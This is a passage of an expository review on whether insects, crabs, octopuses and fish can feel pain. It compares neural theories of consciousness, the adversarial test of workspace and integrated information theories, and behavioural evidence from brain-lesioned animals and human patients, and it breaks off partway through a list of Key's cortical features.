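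In 2007 Merker was among those who held that insects lack the kind of central integration vertebrates have, which would suggest that they feel nothing. By 2016 he thought Barron and Klein had made the middle of the insect brain a plausible candidate for such integration. He still wanted physiologists to check whether the different kinds of information there are combined in shared coordinates. He also suggested looking for an insect version of absence epilepsy, in which people stay awake but briefly lose awareness. If an insect lost its more spontaneous behaviour during such episodes and kept only its automatic routines, he thinks that would be about as close as an outside observer can get to demonstrating sentience.

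The biologist Shelley Adamo replied that Barron and Klein had explained something other than experience. Bees must model their own movements to find their way home, so hardly anyone would dispute that they have such models. Calling this consciousness is the surprising step, and so broad a definition would make some modern robots conscious too. Adamo also thought it premature to dismiss the number of neurons. Extra neurons are a proportionately greater burden for a small brain than for a large one, so if experience requires them, natural selection would have been less likely to produce it in insects.

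The argument about neural resources assumes that experience requires neurons beyond those that build the model, which Barron and Klein deny. Merker also answers it, by comparing sentience to DNA replication, which works the same way whether the strand has a few base pairs or millions. A mechanism for sentience might likewise work at any size, with extra neurons adding detail. He cites an estimate that a person's black-and-white vision through one eye amounts to only about 164,000 picture elements, because vision blurs away from the centre of gaze. A fruit fly has fewer neurons than that in its entire brain, but Merker sees no reason why a useful view of the world should be nearly as sharp as ours.

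The robots are harder to deal with. Klein and Barron insist that the relevant function must have close ties to biological problems and to the ways evolution solved them. This excludes robots, but it doesn't explain why a robot that solved the same problem should be any different. They also reject the demand that scientists always prefer an explanation without experience when one is available. That demand comes from the psychologist Lloyd Morgan, who advised against explaining behaviour by higher mental processes if lower ones will do. Klein and Barron answer that this assumes experience is a *higher* process, whereas they think it is old and widespread. Their answer is fair, but it only removes a presumption against insect experience and gives no positive reason to believe in it.

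### Why an animal might need a common framework

Klein and Barron revised their theory nine years later in *Phenomenal interface theory* (Klein and Barron, 2025). The revised theory no longer requires the brain to contain a simple map of the animal in its world. It starts from what they consider the core problem for a mobile animal, which is deciding what to do next when it has several needs and its circumstances keep changing.

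Their example is a foraging bee. She has to choose between nectar and pollen, save energy, avoid predators and decide when to go home. The value of each option depends on her hunger and on what the colony lacks. She receives most of the reward only after she returns to the hive, and each move changes which moves she can make next. Computer scientists call this a nonlinear multi-objective Markov decision process, and some problems of that type may be impossible to solve exactly in a reasonable time.

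"Nonlinear" here means that the animal can't just add up the different benefits using fixed weights. Suppose a bee has time for one more trip. One patch offers 10 units of nectar and no pollen, another offers 10 of pollen and no nectar, and a third offers 4 of each. If she weights nectar by *w* and pollen by 1 − *w*, the patches score 10*w*, 10(1 − *w*) and 4. One of the first two patches scores at least 5 whatever *w* is, so she never chooses the third. But if the colony needs at least 3 units of each, the third patch is the only good choice.

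The bee therefore has to estimate the value of each action as a list of separate benefits, choose between the lists, and update her estimates after seeing what happens. The phenomenal interface does only the first of these. It takes information in different formats from the senses, the state of the body and memory, and converts it into a framework in which the brain can estimate the lists. *The evolutionary functions of consciousness*, an overview of recent theories, calls this framework a common currency. The term is slightly misleading, because a price is a single number, and Klein and Barron deny that the benefits should reduce to one in any simple linear way.

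Klein and Barron locate the interface in insects in the central complex and the mushroom bodies working together. The central complex can maintain a heading when the insect briefly loses sight of its landmark. The mushroom bodies attach value to things according to the insect's condition. For example, flies are attracted to the smell of food, and learn about food, only when they are hungry. Klein and Barron conclude that an insect represents the world "from here", with everything in it good or bad for that particular insect. They regard this as the basic structure of subjective experience. Other arthropods also have a central complex, so the theory gives some support to the view that crabs feel.

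The theory's weak point is that it lacks its most important element, the conversion itself, which Klein and Barron call π and say is "as yet unknown". They also begin by *assuming* that activity in certain kinds of structure is sufficient for consciousness, and then try to describe what those structures do. They compare themselves to Thomas Hunt Morgan, who worked out how genes on the same chromosome are inherited together before anyone knew how chromosomes carry heredity. The comparison is partly apt, since scientists often describe a mechanism before they fully understand it. But Morgan could check his account against the offspring of his flies, while Klein and Barron have no similar record of what a fly feels to check theirs against.

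The theory's boundaries are also uncertain because π is unidentified. Klein and Barron think slime moulds, pea plants and room-cleaning robots probably don't have π. In the nematode *Caenorhabditis elegans*, different drives run in parallel and inhibit one another, and Klein and Barron see no conversion into a common framework. They are confident that insects do have π, although insect circuits are very different from those of vertebrates. These are all reasonable guesses, but without a description of π, nobody can check whether the insect central complex computes it and the nematode's nervous system doesn't.

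Some behavioural evidence might help. The bumblebees that tolerated heat for stronger sugar could have been adding up weighted values for heat and sugar, which a much simpler arrangement than π could do. No fixed weighting allows a bee to choose the balanced patch in the example above, so that choice would at least count against the simplest rival, though an engineer could presumably program a robot to make it too.

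Klein and Barron are now more explicit about robots. Much of what the interface does resembles deep reinforcement learning, in which a neural network learns which actions bring reward. They object that existing systems of this kind are mostly feedforward and seem much less efficient than brains. An artificial system would have to solve the problem in the right way, and they leave open whether any does. This only partly answers Adamo, because which way of solving the problem is right depends on π.

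### Three theories built on the human brain

Many consciousness researchers instead use theories developed for humans, mostly by studying vision. Three of these theories make general claims about how information has to move.

*Recurrent processing theory*, associated with the neuroscientist Victor Lamme, holds that experience requires signals to return to sensory areas. When a picture appears, a first wave of activity runs from the eye through the primary visual cortex to higher areas. On this theory, the first wave can guide behaviour without experience, which begins only when the higher areas send signals back. Key and colleagues agree that the primary visual cortex needs such feedback to support normal sight. They also mention patients who are blind because of damage to that area but see flashes of light when doctors stimulate higher visual areas directly. So experience can't always depend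 on a loop through the primary visual cortex, though loops among the higher areas might be enough.

If any recurrent loop were sufficient, almost every animal with a brain would feel, including the fly larva, whose brain has many loops. Klein and Barron point out that even the antennal and visual lobes, where insects first process smell and sight, receive signals back from the brain's integrative centres. A supporter of the theory could reply that only certain loops count, such as those that organise a visual scene into objects, but would then need to specify which loops count in an animal without a visual cortex.

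According to *global workspace theory*, most of the brain's specialised processes run without consciousness, and information becomes conscious only when the brain amplifies it and broadcasts it to many systems at once. The theory's supporters call this event ignition. On this view, a crab doesn't feel a wound to its claw if the signal from the wound affects only the muscles of that claw. It may feel the wound if the signal is also available for choosing a shelter, learning about places and deciding whether to fight.

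The version that neuroscientists usually test gives a leading role to the prefrontal cortex, at the front of the brain. Key and colleagues cite a supporting experiment in which researchers removed large areas of monkeys' cortex, including the upper part of the prefrontal cortex, but left the visual cortex intact. The monkeys went blind at once but began to recover over the following months. When the researchers also removed the lower frontal cortex, the blindness became permanent. Because the monkeys couldn't say what they saw, even this evidence about architecture relies on behaviour.

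Insects have no prefrontal cortex, but they might have some other means of broadcasting information. Klein and Barron at first assumed that a workspace would demand unreasonably sophisticated processing, but later acknowledged that Murray Shanahan, one of their commentators, had found some points of agreement between their view and the workspace view.

*Integrated information theory* requires a system to be a whole whose causal structure exceeds that of its parts. Its measure, called phi, concerns how much information a system's present state carries about its past and future, and how much of that information is lost when the system is cut at its weakest point. In a simplified example with two units, A copies at every step what B did one step earlier, and B copies A. The pair has four possible states, and its present state identifies which of them it was in before, which is 2 bits of information.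 If the connection from A to B is cut by replacing its signals with random noise, B's state no longer carries any information about the past, but A's state still identifies what B did, so 1 bit is left. Cutting the other connection instead also leaves 1 bit. Even the least damaging cut therefore loses 1 bit, so the pair is more than two separate units.

If B copies A but sends nothing back, a cut that blocks signals from B to A changes nothing, so the loss is zero and phi is zero. The same is true of any purely feedforward network, however large it is or sophisticated its behaviour. Critics use this result against the theory in what they call the unfolding argument. The theory's current mathematics is much more complicated than this example, and no one is close to being able to calculate phi for a whole brain.

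### The test of two theories against each other

Supporters of the workspace and integrated information theories agreed to a direct test, reported in *Adversarial testing of global neuronal workspace and integrated information theories of consciousness* (Ferrante, Gorska-Klimowska and colleagues, *Nature*, 2025). Both sides and a group of neutral researchers agreed in advance on the predictions and on which results would count as failures. The neutral researchers then collected and analysed the data.

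The researchers recruited 256 people. Of these, 120 lay in a scanner that tracks blood flow in the brain, 102 had the magnetic fields of their brains recorded, and 34 were epilepsy patients who already had electrodes inside their skulls. Everyone looked at pictures of faces, objects, letters and letter-like shapes, many of them in different orientations, which stayed on the screen for 0.5, 1 or 1.5 seconds. The participants watched for a few specified targets, and some of the main analyses used only pictures irrelevant to that task. The researchers hoped this would separate the brain activity involved in seeing a picture from that involved in deciding what to do about it.

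Integrated information theorists expected the brain to hold what a person sees mainly at the back of the cortex, and workspace theorists expected the prefrontal cortex to hold it as well. From the implanted electrodes, a computer could tell faces from objects with over 95 per cent accuracy using the back of the cortex and about 70 per cent using the prefrontal cortex, which fits both theories. But it could tell which way a face was pointing only from the back of the cortex. The magnetic recordings contained a faint trace of this information in the prefrontal cortex, though it may have leaked from other areas. People plainly saw which way the faces pointed, so this is a problem for the view that everything conscious passes through a prefrontal workspace.

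The researchers also looked at how an experience lasts. According to the workspace theory, the prefrontal cortex should have responded briefly when a picture appeared and again when it vanished. Many prefrontal electrodes recorded the first response, but in the planned analysis none of the 655 recorded both. This was the most serious failure for the workspace theory. Weak signals are unlikely to explain it, because the same method found such pairs elsewhere in the brain. Integrated information theorists had predicted activity at the back of the cortex for as long as the picture stayed visible, and 25 of 657 electrodes there showed it. That was enough for the prediction to pass, although information about which way a face was turned faded after half a second, while people were still looking at it.

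The last predictions were about communication between regions. Integrated information theorists expected early visual areas to stay synchronised with areas specialised for faces or objects throughout the experience. The researchers found only brief synchrony, at the wrong frequencies, which they consider the most direct challenge to the theory. But only 12 electrodes lay in the early visual areas, compared with 472 in the prefrontal cortex, so the researchers may have missed some synchrony. The workspace theory's prediction also failed on the measure agreed in advance, but did better on an exploratory one, which detected links with the prefrontal cortex at about the predicted time.

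Ferrante and colleagues did not declare either theory the winner. They tested where and when each theory expects activity in the human cortex, because nobody can yet directly test the mathematical or computational core of either one. A workspace theorist could give up the claim about the prefrontal cortex and keep the idea of broadcasting. *Beyond Cortical Signatures*, a later paper on how scientists measure consciousness, argues that the more important lesson is about the measurements, because several theories share the failed predictions.

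We can infer little about crabs and insects from these results. The participants clearly saw every picture, so the experiment didn't compare a brain that feels with one that doesn't, and it concerned sight rather than pain. But little of what people saw appeared in the prefrontal cortex, which makes it harder to exclude an animal simply for lacking one. *Protocol for testing global neuronal workspace and integrated information theories of consciousness* (Gibbons, McBride and colleagues, 2026) describes plans to test the two theories in monkeys and mice. Both animals have a cortex, so applying the results to crabs will still require a large extrapolation.

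### The echo of a magnetic pulse

Doctors sometimes need to know whether an unresponsive patient is conscious, even though theorists still disagree about consciousness. The perturbational complexity index is a numerical measure they can use. A magnetic coil held against the head delivers a brief pulse to the cortex, and electrodes on the scalp record how the activity spreads. A computer then tabulates which areas responded at which moments and measures how far the table can be compressed, the way a program compresses a file.

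The response of three brain areas at four moments can be written as three rows of four digits, with a 1 wherever the pulse changed the activity and a 0 elsewhere. If the rows are 1010, 1010 and 1010, the computer can store one row and an instruction to repeat it. It can't shorten 1101, 0110 and 1011 in this way. In deep sleep, the response to the pulse tends to be either local or widespread but uniform, and both kinds compress well. In a waking person, the response spreads widely and differs from place to place, so it compresses poorly and the index is high. The idea comes from integrated information theory, but doctors can use the index without accepting the theory.

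Casarotto and colleagues validated the index in 2016 on 150 people who could say whether they had been conscious. Some were awake, some had been dreaming or under an anaesthetic that leaves people with vivid experiences, and others had been in dreamless sleep or fully anaesthetised. A cut-off of 0.31 separated the conscious from the unconscious cases without error. The researchers then applied the cut-off to patients who couldn't communicate. Of the 38 whom doctors had judged minimally conscious from their behaviour, 36 scored above it, as did 9 of the 43 in a vegetative state.

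These figures are impressive, and they are a real example of neural evidence correcting a judgement based on behaviour. If a patient shows no sign of awareness but responds to the pulse as conscious people do, it seems right to suspect that the patient is conscious. People can trust the index in that case because they have checked it against other humans' reports.

The index is hard to measure in a crab because the pulse affects a patch of tissue larger than the animal's whole brain, and scalp recordings depend on large sheets of aligned neurons, which crabs don't have. Researchers could avoid both problems by placing electrodes directly in the brain. But they would have no reason to expect the cut-off of 0.31 to apply, because no crab can say afterwards whether it was conscious. They could still compare awake crabs with anaesthetised ones. A large drop in the index under anaesthetic would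 be a similarity to humans, but it would only show that the crab's brain had changed state. The index was built to test whether a being known to be capable of feeling is conscious at a given moment, and a crab's capacity to feel is still in question.

### Which beings each account includes

Godfrey-Smith (2024), in *Inferring Consciousness in Phylogenetically Distant Organisms*, proposes a criterion that depends less on human anatomy. He links felt experience to interactions between neurons combined with large-scale patterns of activity across the brain. Octopuses and bees have neither a cortex nor a thalamus, the relay station beneath the cortex, but he argues that such patterns occur in arthropods, vertebrates and cephalopods. He also expects differences of degree to replace the simple division between conscious and non-conscious animals. He describes both his account and its rivals as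 speculative.

Theorists who developed their ideas on humans have often not considered animals distantly related to us. Chittka and colleagues survey the evidence on insects but leave it to future work to apply the workspace and integrated information theories to them. The results will depend largely on how literally one takes each theory. Fish, octopuses and insects have no workspace if it must include a prefrontal cortex, but any of them might have one if it only has to broadcast information widely.

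In the table below, "uncommitted" means that the works named above take no firm position, and any words after it describe what the account seems to imply. The last row shows the model of stacked forward models for comparison.

| Account | Fish | Octopuses | Insects | Purely feedforward network |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Midbrain interface (Merker) | Yes | Uncommitted | Uncommitted; plausible, but needs testing | Uncommitted |
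| Model of the body in space (Barron and Klein) | Yes | Uncommitted; open to including them | Yes | Uncommitted |
| Phenomenal interface (Klein and Barron) | Yes | Uncommitted | Yes | Uncommitted; doubtful |
| Recurrent processing | Uncommitted; yes if sensory loops are enough | Uncommitted; yes if sensory loops are enough | Uncommitted; yes if sensory loops are enough | No |
| Global workspace | Uncommitted; no if it needs a prefrontal cortex | Uncommitted; no if it needs a prefrontal cortex | Uncommitted; no if it needs a prefrontal cortex | Uncommitted; no if ignition needs returning signals |
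| Integrated information | Uncommitted; probably to some degree | Uncommitted; probably to some degree | Uncommitted; probably to some degree | No |
| Large-scale dynamics (Godfrey-Smith) | Probably, as a matter of degree | Probably, as a matter of degree | Probably, as a matter of degree | Uncommitted |
| Stacked forward models (Key and colleagues) | Very probably not | Very probably not | Very probably not | No, because errors must return to the models |

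## Whether pain-like behaviour can occur without feeling

Researchers disagree about whether feeling depends on the cortex, the midbrain or something else, but most agree that an animal needs a brain to feel. Yet animals that have lost their brains can still show some of the behaviour that people take as a sign of pain. If they do so without feeling, the same behaviour is weaker evidence of pain in a crab or an octopus with an intact brain. Physiologists have argued about such cases since 1853, when Eduard Pflüger published his experiments on decapitated frogs.

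### The headless frog

Pflüger's best-known experiment became a standard exercise for physiology students. The philosopher Alexander Klein describes it in *The Curious Case of the Decapitated Frog* (2016). The experimenter hangs a brainless frog from a hook and touches its thigh with paper dipped in acetic acid. The frog wipes the acid away with a foot. The experimenter rinses the thigh, waits five minutes, cuts off the foot that did the wiping and applies the acid again. The frog then usually wipes with its other foot, or rubs its thigh against a nearby surface.

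Pflüger concluded that the spinal cord produces a consciousness of its own, because the headless frog seemed to choose a new way of removing the acid. Key and colleagues recount that he saw discomfort in a headless frog's restless movements, and fear in the way it hid a foot that someone had pulled. He also argued that if a headless animal and an intact one react alike to fire on the skin, pain must arise below the cut.

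Friedrich Goltz removed the forebrains of frogs and found that they ignored prey even when starving, and sat motionless for long periods. He concluded that the forebrain is responsible for mental life. He also thought only the animal itself can know what it feels, so an observer may assume that an animal that doesn't respond to a stimulus probably doesn't feel it, but can conclude nothing about feeling when the animal does respond.

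Goltz held to this even though his own brain-damaged frogs could find their way around obstacles. One was swimming towards the surface when it met an upturned jar, so it swam back down to get out and then went up again. Another hopped around a barrier towards a window when he irritated its hind legs, and found a new route when he moved the barrier.

These abilities depend on which parts of the brain are left. T. H. Huxley reported in 1870 that a frog without its cerebral hemispheres can still see, swim and jump, but only when something prompts it, and that a frog that has also lost its cerebellum can't jump. Pflüger's result is harder to explain by remaining brain tissue, because William Rutherford found in 1871 that a frog still switches to its other foot when its spinal cord is cut off from the whole brain.

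If an experimenter lays a brainless frog on its back, holds one leg straight up and puts acid on it, the frog raises its other leg to the same odd position and wipes. Few frogs can have practised this movement, which is evidence against the philosopher Rudolph Lotze's suggestion that the frog's nervous system learned such movements before the brain was removed.

Another of Goltz's experiments seemed to count against feeling in the spinal cord. According to the biographical entry *Goltz, Friedrich Leopold*, he slowly heated a brainless frog in a water bath, and it did not react. One might expect a frog that could feel to struggle. But *Effects of Temperature on Reflex Action*, a letter from the same controversy, describes gradually heated water as a very slight stimulus compared with acid. It adds that reactions to chemicals also weakened or disappeared in the later stages of heating. The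 heat may therefore have disabled the frog's reflexes, in which case its stillness is weak evidence about what it felt.

Pflüger's main ally in Britain, the critic and physiologist George Henry Lewes, expected a decapitated animal to show whatever outward sign of sensation his opponents chose. He argued that they would then have to attribute sensation to the headless animal or admit that they had no reason to attribute it to intact animals.

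Not every sign survives the loss of the cerebral hemispheres. Frogs without them stop acting spontaneously, and Lewes himself had once treated spontaneous action as a sign of will. He later gave up this criterion, partly because he thought nobody could draw a sharp line between spontaneous and triggered actions. But behaviour still distinguishes an intact frog, which goes after prey, from a frog without a forebrain, which starves beside it.

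Huxley preferred to accept that consciousness never causes behaviour, comparing it to a steam engine's whistle, which accompanies the engine's work without affecting it. William James complained that such arguments could "eat each other up to all eternity". In Klein's account, no experiment ended the quarrel. Physiologists sided with Huxley because looking for mechanical reflexes led to more discoveries. That was a good reason to study reflexes, but it didn't show that a frog's spinal cord feels nothing.

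### Flies, spinal cords and severed arms

Later experiments extend the problem to behaviour that looks more complicated than wiping. Key and Brown cite evidence that male fruit flies can perform their courtship ritual without a head. This shows that circuits outside the brain can produce a long, apparently goal-directed sequence, so complexity alone is a poor sign of feeling. It doesn't tell us how an intact male chooses whom to court, because a headless fly can't see a female.

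Flexibility is not much better evidence of feeling. An isolated vertebrate spinal cord can produce different patterns of activity for different movements, and the circuits that control an animal's limbs can switch between swimming and stepping.

Learning is a harder case for defenders of behavioural criteria. Birch points out in *The search for invertebrate consciousness* that the nematode *Caenorhabditis elegans*, which has only 302 neurons, can learn to avoid something harmful, and so can a rat's spinal cord after researchers have disconnected it from the brain. Birch doesn't rule out that either is conscious, but thinks it would be credulous to infer consciousness from this kind of learning alone. Learning about harm is one of the eight criteria in the 2021 report on octopuses and crabs, and anyone who uses that criterion needs to ask what kind of learning an animal has shown.

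*What Is It Like to Be a Bass?* (Mason and Lavery, 2022) collects evidence on plants, single-celled organisms, spinal cords cut off from the brain, mammals and birds without a cerebrum, and humans who are unaware of a stimulus. These subjects can approach or withdraw from things, show what looks like emotion and tell stimuli apart. Their reactions can also change when they are short of food or have received a painkiller. Mason and Lavery call measures like these red herrings, because subjects that presumably feel nothing can pass them. The painkiller finding adds to the doubts about experiments that infer pain in crustaceans from a drug's effect.

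A severed octopus arm will accept a piece of sardine but reject one soaked in bitter quinine. Key and Brown treat this as a reflex that the arm's own circuits produce and the brain can encourage or suppress. An octopus no longer rejects objects after surgeons remove the part of its brain above the gullet, but it still rejects them if the surgeons spare a group of lobes there called the inferior frontal system.

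We can be less sure that a severed octopus arm feels nothing than that a human leg feels nothing below a spinal injury. The eight arms contain about 350 million neurons, or about 44 million each, while the central brain has about 40 million, excluding the large lobes behind the eyes. A severed arm has no mouth to feed or body to steer, and few theorists would expect it to feel. But the argument that it feels nothing rests on theories of what feeling requires rather than on the arm's behaviour.

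### The octopus that kept its grip

Key and Brown base a more ambitious argument on older experiments in which researchers damaged octopuses' brains. The octopuses had cut optic nerves, so they had to tell two objects apart by touch. Taking one brought a piece of sardine, and taking the other brought a mild electric shock. Within a few trials, intact animals pushed the second object away. The researchers then tested octopuses with different parts of the upper brain removed:

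- Octopuses that had lost the entire upper brain kept accepting the object despite the shocks.
- Octopuses that had kept only the inferior frontal system could learn to reject it again, although they could no longer walk or swim.
- Octopuses that had lost only the inferior frontal system moved normally but didn't reject the object. After a shock they swam rapidly away, dragging it with them in a tight grip.

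Key and Brown reason that if octopuses feel pain at all, the ones that swam away still felt it, but it didn't make them let go. They conclude that pain doesn't drive this kind of learning, and that avoidance learning is therefore not evidence of pain.

The conclusion doesn't follow from the fact that these animals kept their grip. Pain could be needed for learning without being enough for it, because the octopus must also connect the pain with the object and use that connection to control its arm. Removing the circuit that does this would leave an octopus that feels pain but doesn't learn from it.

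Key and Brown's own comparison with humans supports this reading. They note that the wiring of the inferior frontal system resembles that of the hippocampus, which people need to learn from pain and remember it, but not to feel it. Someone with a damaged hippocampus might feel a burn and later not remember it. We would not conclude from this that pain plays no part in how other people learn to avoid burns.

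Key and Brown have a better argument from the octopuses that kept only the inferior frontal system. Nerve fibres carry signals from the arms straight to this system, and Key and Brown find no route by which pain arising in the lower brain could reach it. If pain taught these animals to reject the object, the inferior frontal system must have produced it. But octopuses without that system still flee, so the pain behind fleeing would have to arise somewhere else. They can also still learn about shocks by sight, which depends on other lobes again. Key and Brown think it unlikely that one animal has so many separate sources of pain, especially in lobes that seem built for memory.

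This makes it fairly plausible that an octopus can learn by touch without feeling the shock. Long training produces some learning even after further damage to the inferior frontal system. Key and Brown compare the simple circuit that remains to the one the sea slug *Aplysia* uses to learn to withdraw its gill.

But an intact octopus may not learn in the same way as a damaged one. It might feel the shock in one part of its brain and use that feeling to guide its behaviour, while simpler circuits elsewhere learn on their own. The experiments show that fleeing and learning about an object rely on different circuits, and they make avoidance learning weaker evidence of feeling, but they don't settle whether the shock hurts.

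Wound-tending can also continue after extensive brain damage. Some octopuses shed an injured arm, groom the stump and shield it with their other arms. They kept grooming and shielding the stump after losing most of the upper brain, as long as some of the lobes controlling body movement remained, but stopped when those lobes were gone too. Key and Brown take this as evidence that the behaviour is automatic. However, an octopus without those lobes can hardly coordinate its movements, so we can't tell from the loss of guarding whether feeling was involved. We can't tell from the cases where guarding continued either, because those animals still had the lower brain and part of the upper brain.

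### People who respond without feeling

We can only assume that the damaged nervous systems of all these animals feel nothing. Humans are a better test because they can say whether they felt anything. People with spinal injuries will pull their feet away if someone tickles the soles, though they report no feeling there. Huxley argued that if a man's spinal cord isn't conscious, a frog's probably isn't either.

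Lewes could have replied that the cord might have a separate consciousness that can't reach the parts of the brain that speak, so the patient's report would be true only of the brain. Huxley admitted that no logic could refute this, but he saw no reason to believe in a consciousness that could never make itself known. That seems right for humans, since a hidden consciousness would explain nothing about the twitching foot that a reflex doesn't. His inference from humans to frogs is weaker, because a frog's isolated cord can find a new way to wipe off acid, while the patient's foot only twitches.

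Some people with damage to the primary visual cortex have blindsight. They say they see nothing in part of their visual field, but when an experimenter makes them choose between answers about what is there, they do better than chance. On the usual interpretation, their brains use visual information without any experience of seeing.

*Unlimited Associative Learning and the Theory-Light Approach to Non-human Consciousness* (Gottlieb, 2024) describes a rival interpretation, on which these patients have faint experiences that they are too cautious to report. To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose a signal in the patient's brain averages 1 when there is a dim light and 0 in darkness, and varies randomly in both cases with a standard deviation of 1. A patient who claims to see the light only when the signal exceeds 3 will report about 2 per cent of the lights. If the same patient has to say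 which of two moments contained the light, and picks the one with the stronger signal, they will be right about 76 per cent of the time.

The same signal produces both results, so good guesses combined with denials don't prove whether the signal was conscious. Because of this dispute, blindsight is not a clear case of behaviour without experience. The dispute also shows that human reports are less decisive than they first appear.

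People may also learn from things they don't report perceiving. Key and Brown cite a study in which people learned new pairings of seen and spoken words presented too weakly for them to notice. They also cite earlier work suggesting that people can learn which actions bring rewards without being aware of the relevant signals. In *The search for invertebrate consciousness*, Birch questions an experiment of this kind by Scott and colleagues. Scott and colleagues left out participants who said they had heard a spoken name, but may have kept some who consciously heard a sound without recognising it as a name.

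Human cases also count against Goltz's idea that a lack of response suggests a lack of feeling. In *The Edge of Sentience*, Birch describes Kate Bainbridge, who was unresponsive for about five months at age 26 after inflammation of the brain and spinal cord. The people treating her presumed that she was unconscious. When she could communicate again, she said that being suctioned through the mouth had frightened her and that she had tried to hold her breath to escape the pain.

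### Abilities that conscious perception might help

Defenders of behavioural evidence can accept all this and look for behaviour that people manage better when they are conscious of something. Birch proposes this in *The search for invertebrate consciousness*. His facilitation hypothesis is that, other things being equal, perceiving a stimulus consciously rather than unconsciously makes a group of abilities easier to use on it. The hypothesis rules out Huxley's steam-whistle view of consciousness, at least for thought, because it requires consciousness to affect what an animal can do. Birch suggests three abilities that belong to the group.

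Trace conditioning is learning across a time gap. A person hears a tone, the tone stops, and about a second later a puff of air hits one eye. After enough repetitions, the person may blink at the tone, before the puff arrives. In an experiment Clark and Squire published in 1998, only people who had noticed that the puff followed the tone learned to do this. People distracted by a film did not. When the tone and the puff overlapped, people could learn without noticing the connection.

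Two later studies confirmed that people who were unaware of the connection between the tone and the puff couldn't learn it when a gap separated the two. One of these studies did not replicate the finding that awareness makes no difference when the tone and puff overlap, and some critics think that all human learning of this sort requires awareness. If they are right, trace conditioning isn't unusual in requiring awareness, but it could still be a marker of it.

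Gottlieb has stronger doubts, citing a 2012 study in which people showed a form of trace conditioning while asleep. He also emphasises attention. In a later version of Clark and Squire's experiment, people who tried to predict the puff learned the connection, while people who tried to predict their own blinks did not, presumably because they were attending to the wrong thing. Attention can occur without consciousness if, as some evidence suggests, people with blindsight can attend to the part of their visual field where they report seeing nothing.

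Another problem with using these results to detect pain is that the people watching the film presumably felt the air hit their eyes, even though they weren't aware that the tone predicted it. The experiment therefore compares people who noticed a pattern with people who didn't, and both groups had feelings. An animal that fails the test might likewise have feelings without noticing the pattern.

*Rapid reversal learning* means quickly learning that a rule has changed. In an experiment by Travers and colleagues, arrowheads appeared on a screen before a target, and participants had to say which side the target was on. Some participants saw the arrowheads clearly, while others were kept from consciously seeing them by a second image, a technique called masking. The hidden arrowheads still biased responses in the direction they pointed. But when the experimenters reversed the relation between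 the arrowheads and the target, only the participants who consciously saw the arrowheads adjusted within a block of 100 trials. The experiment didn't test whether the others would adjust over thousands of trials.

This is better evidence for Birch's hypothesis than the trace conditioning, because the experimenters varied awareness of the stimulus itself.

*Cross-modal learning* connects information from different senses, such as a smell and a sound, and the evidence about it is the most disputed. Seeing a speaker's lips can change which syllable a person hears, but Palmer and Ramsey found that this effect disappears when people don't consciously see the lips. Because the effect involves perception rather than learning, people might still learn connections between senses unconsciously. An experiment by Scott and colleagues suggests that they can, though some participants may have been conscious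 of the sounds. Birch calls the evidence inconclusive and claims only that consciousness makes such learning easier.

Birch doesn't think that finding all three abilities in a bee would settle whether it is conscious, because a critic could say that bees do unconsciously what people do consciously. He therefore proposes masking stimuli for bees too. If the same mask stopped a bee from learning across a gap in time, reversing a rule and connecting two senses, but left simpler learning intact, the bee would show the pattern that conscious and unconscious perception are supposed to produce in humans. It would be hard to explain why the three abilities failed together unless they depended on something in common.

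That common factor could still be attention, or a memory store that works without feeling. Gottlieb also objects that only a few theories of consciousness clearly imply that trace conditioning is evidence of consciousness, so the proposal isn't as neutral between theories as Birch intends. This objection would matter less if the human results were solid, since a reliable link in people would be evidence even if no theory explained it, but only the results on reversal learning currently come close. Faunalytics' *How Should We Go About Looking For Invertebrate Consciousness?*, a summary of Birch's paper, says that bees seem capable of all three kinds of learning, but that researchers had not yet studied invertebrates systematically enough to test the whole proposal.

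### Which behavioural tests survive

The table ranks the main behavioural tests from weakest to strongest, according to how well they hold up against these cases.

| Behaviour | Cases that count against it | Value as evidence of feeling |
|---|---|---|
| Pulling away from harm | People with spinal injuries; severed octopus arms | Almost none |
| Wiping or rejecting something harmful, even by a new method | Spinal frogs; severed octopus arms | Very little |
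| Reacting less after a painkiller | Some of the subjects that Mason and Lavery describe | Little, unless the drug changes a later choice |
| Simple learned avoidance | Isolated rat spinal cords; nematodes; perhaps octopuses that have kept only the inferior frontal system | Little |
| Grooming and guarding a wound for some time | Octopuses that have lost most of the upper brain, though not all of it | Some |
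| Remembering a place or signal and weighing harm against reward | No clear case among those above | Moderate |
| Trace, reversal and cross-modal learning that fail together under masking | None so far, but the human evidence is mixed | Potentially the strongest |

In *Features relevant to invertebrate sentience, part 3*, Schukraft also regards simple conditioning as poor evidence of sentience, and learning that depends on context or has long-lasting effects on behaviour as better evidence. On this ranking, an octopus choosing a chamber or a bumblebee choosing a hot feeder by its colour is better evidence than a crab rubbing its claw.

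The tests in the lower rows do well partly because headless animals can't take them. A spinal rat can't walk to a chamber it remembers, so we can't learn from its failure whether the task requires feeling. Intact animals can also fail for reasons unrelated to feeling. *Towards a neuroethological approach to consciousness* (2025) reports that tests of working memory and attention give strong results in mammals and birds but mixed ones in fish and insects, and notes that these tests need long training and may not suit an animal's natural behaviour. A better way to find out whether a task can be done without feeling is to give it to people who can see, hear and move normally but are unaware of the crucial stimulus. Researchers have done this mostly with arrows, tones and words, and much less with painful stimuli.

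## Whether a missing circuit shows that an animal cannot feel

Since a nervous system can produce pain-like behaviour without feeling, some researchers look instead for the circuits that feeling requires. Brian Key looked for them in fish several years before he and his colleagues turned to flies, and concluded that fish lack them and so feel no pain. People kill billions of fish for food every year, as the fish biologist Culum Brown notes in *Fish pain* (2016), so it matters a great deal whether this kind of argument can work.

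### What Key looked for in fish

Key (2014), in *Fish do not feel pain and its implications for understanding phenomenal consciousness*, begins by arguing that each reason people give for thinking that fish feel pain has a simpler explanation. Fish escape from harm, but a young zebrafish still swims away from a touch after researchers cut its spinal cord off from its brain. Morphine reduces fishes' reactions, but could do this by acting in the spinal cord. Harmful treatment can raise their level of the stress hormone cortisol, but the level doesn't rise in step with the severity of the treatment, and several sources of stress at once can even lower it.

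Key also thinks an animal in pain would spare an injured part until it healed, and fish don't do this. Fish that have lost part or all of the tail fin keep swimming against a current, and fish with fin rot, a disease that eats the fins away, feed and swim normally. His expectation is reasonable for a mammal with a sore leg, but injured squid don't tend their wounds either, and a fish that stopped using its tail could hardly feed or escape.

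Other injuries do change how fish behave. Resilience's *Researchers are finding evidence that fish feel pain* (2026) describes work from the early 2000s in which the biologist Lynne Sneddon injected weak acid into the lips of rainbow trout. The trout rubbed their mouths against the tank, rocked from side to side and ignored food, and morphine mostly restored their usual behaviour.

Because Key doesn't trust behaviour to settle the matter, he asks what is special about the mammalian cortex. He lists five features:

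- separate regions that process different kinds of information
- maps, in which different places in the brain correspond to different parts of the body or the visual field
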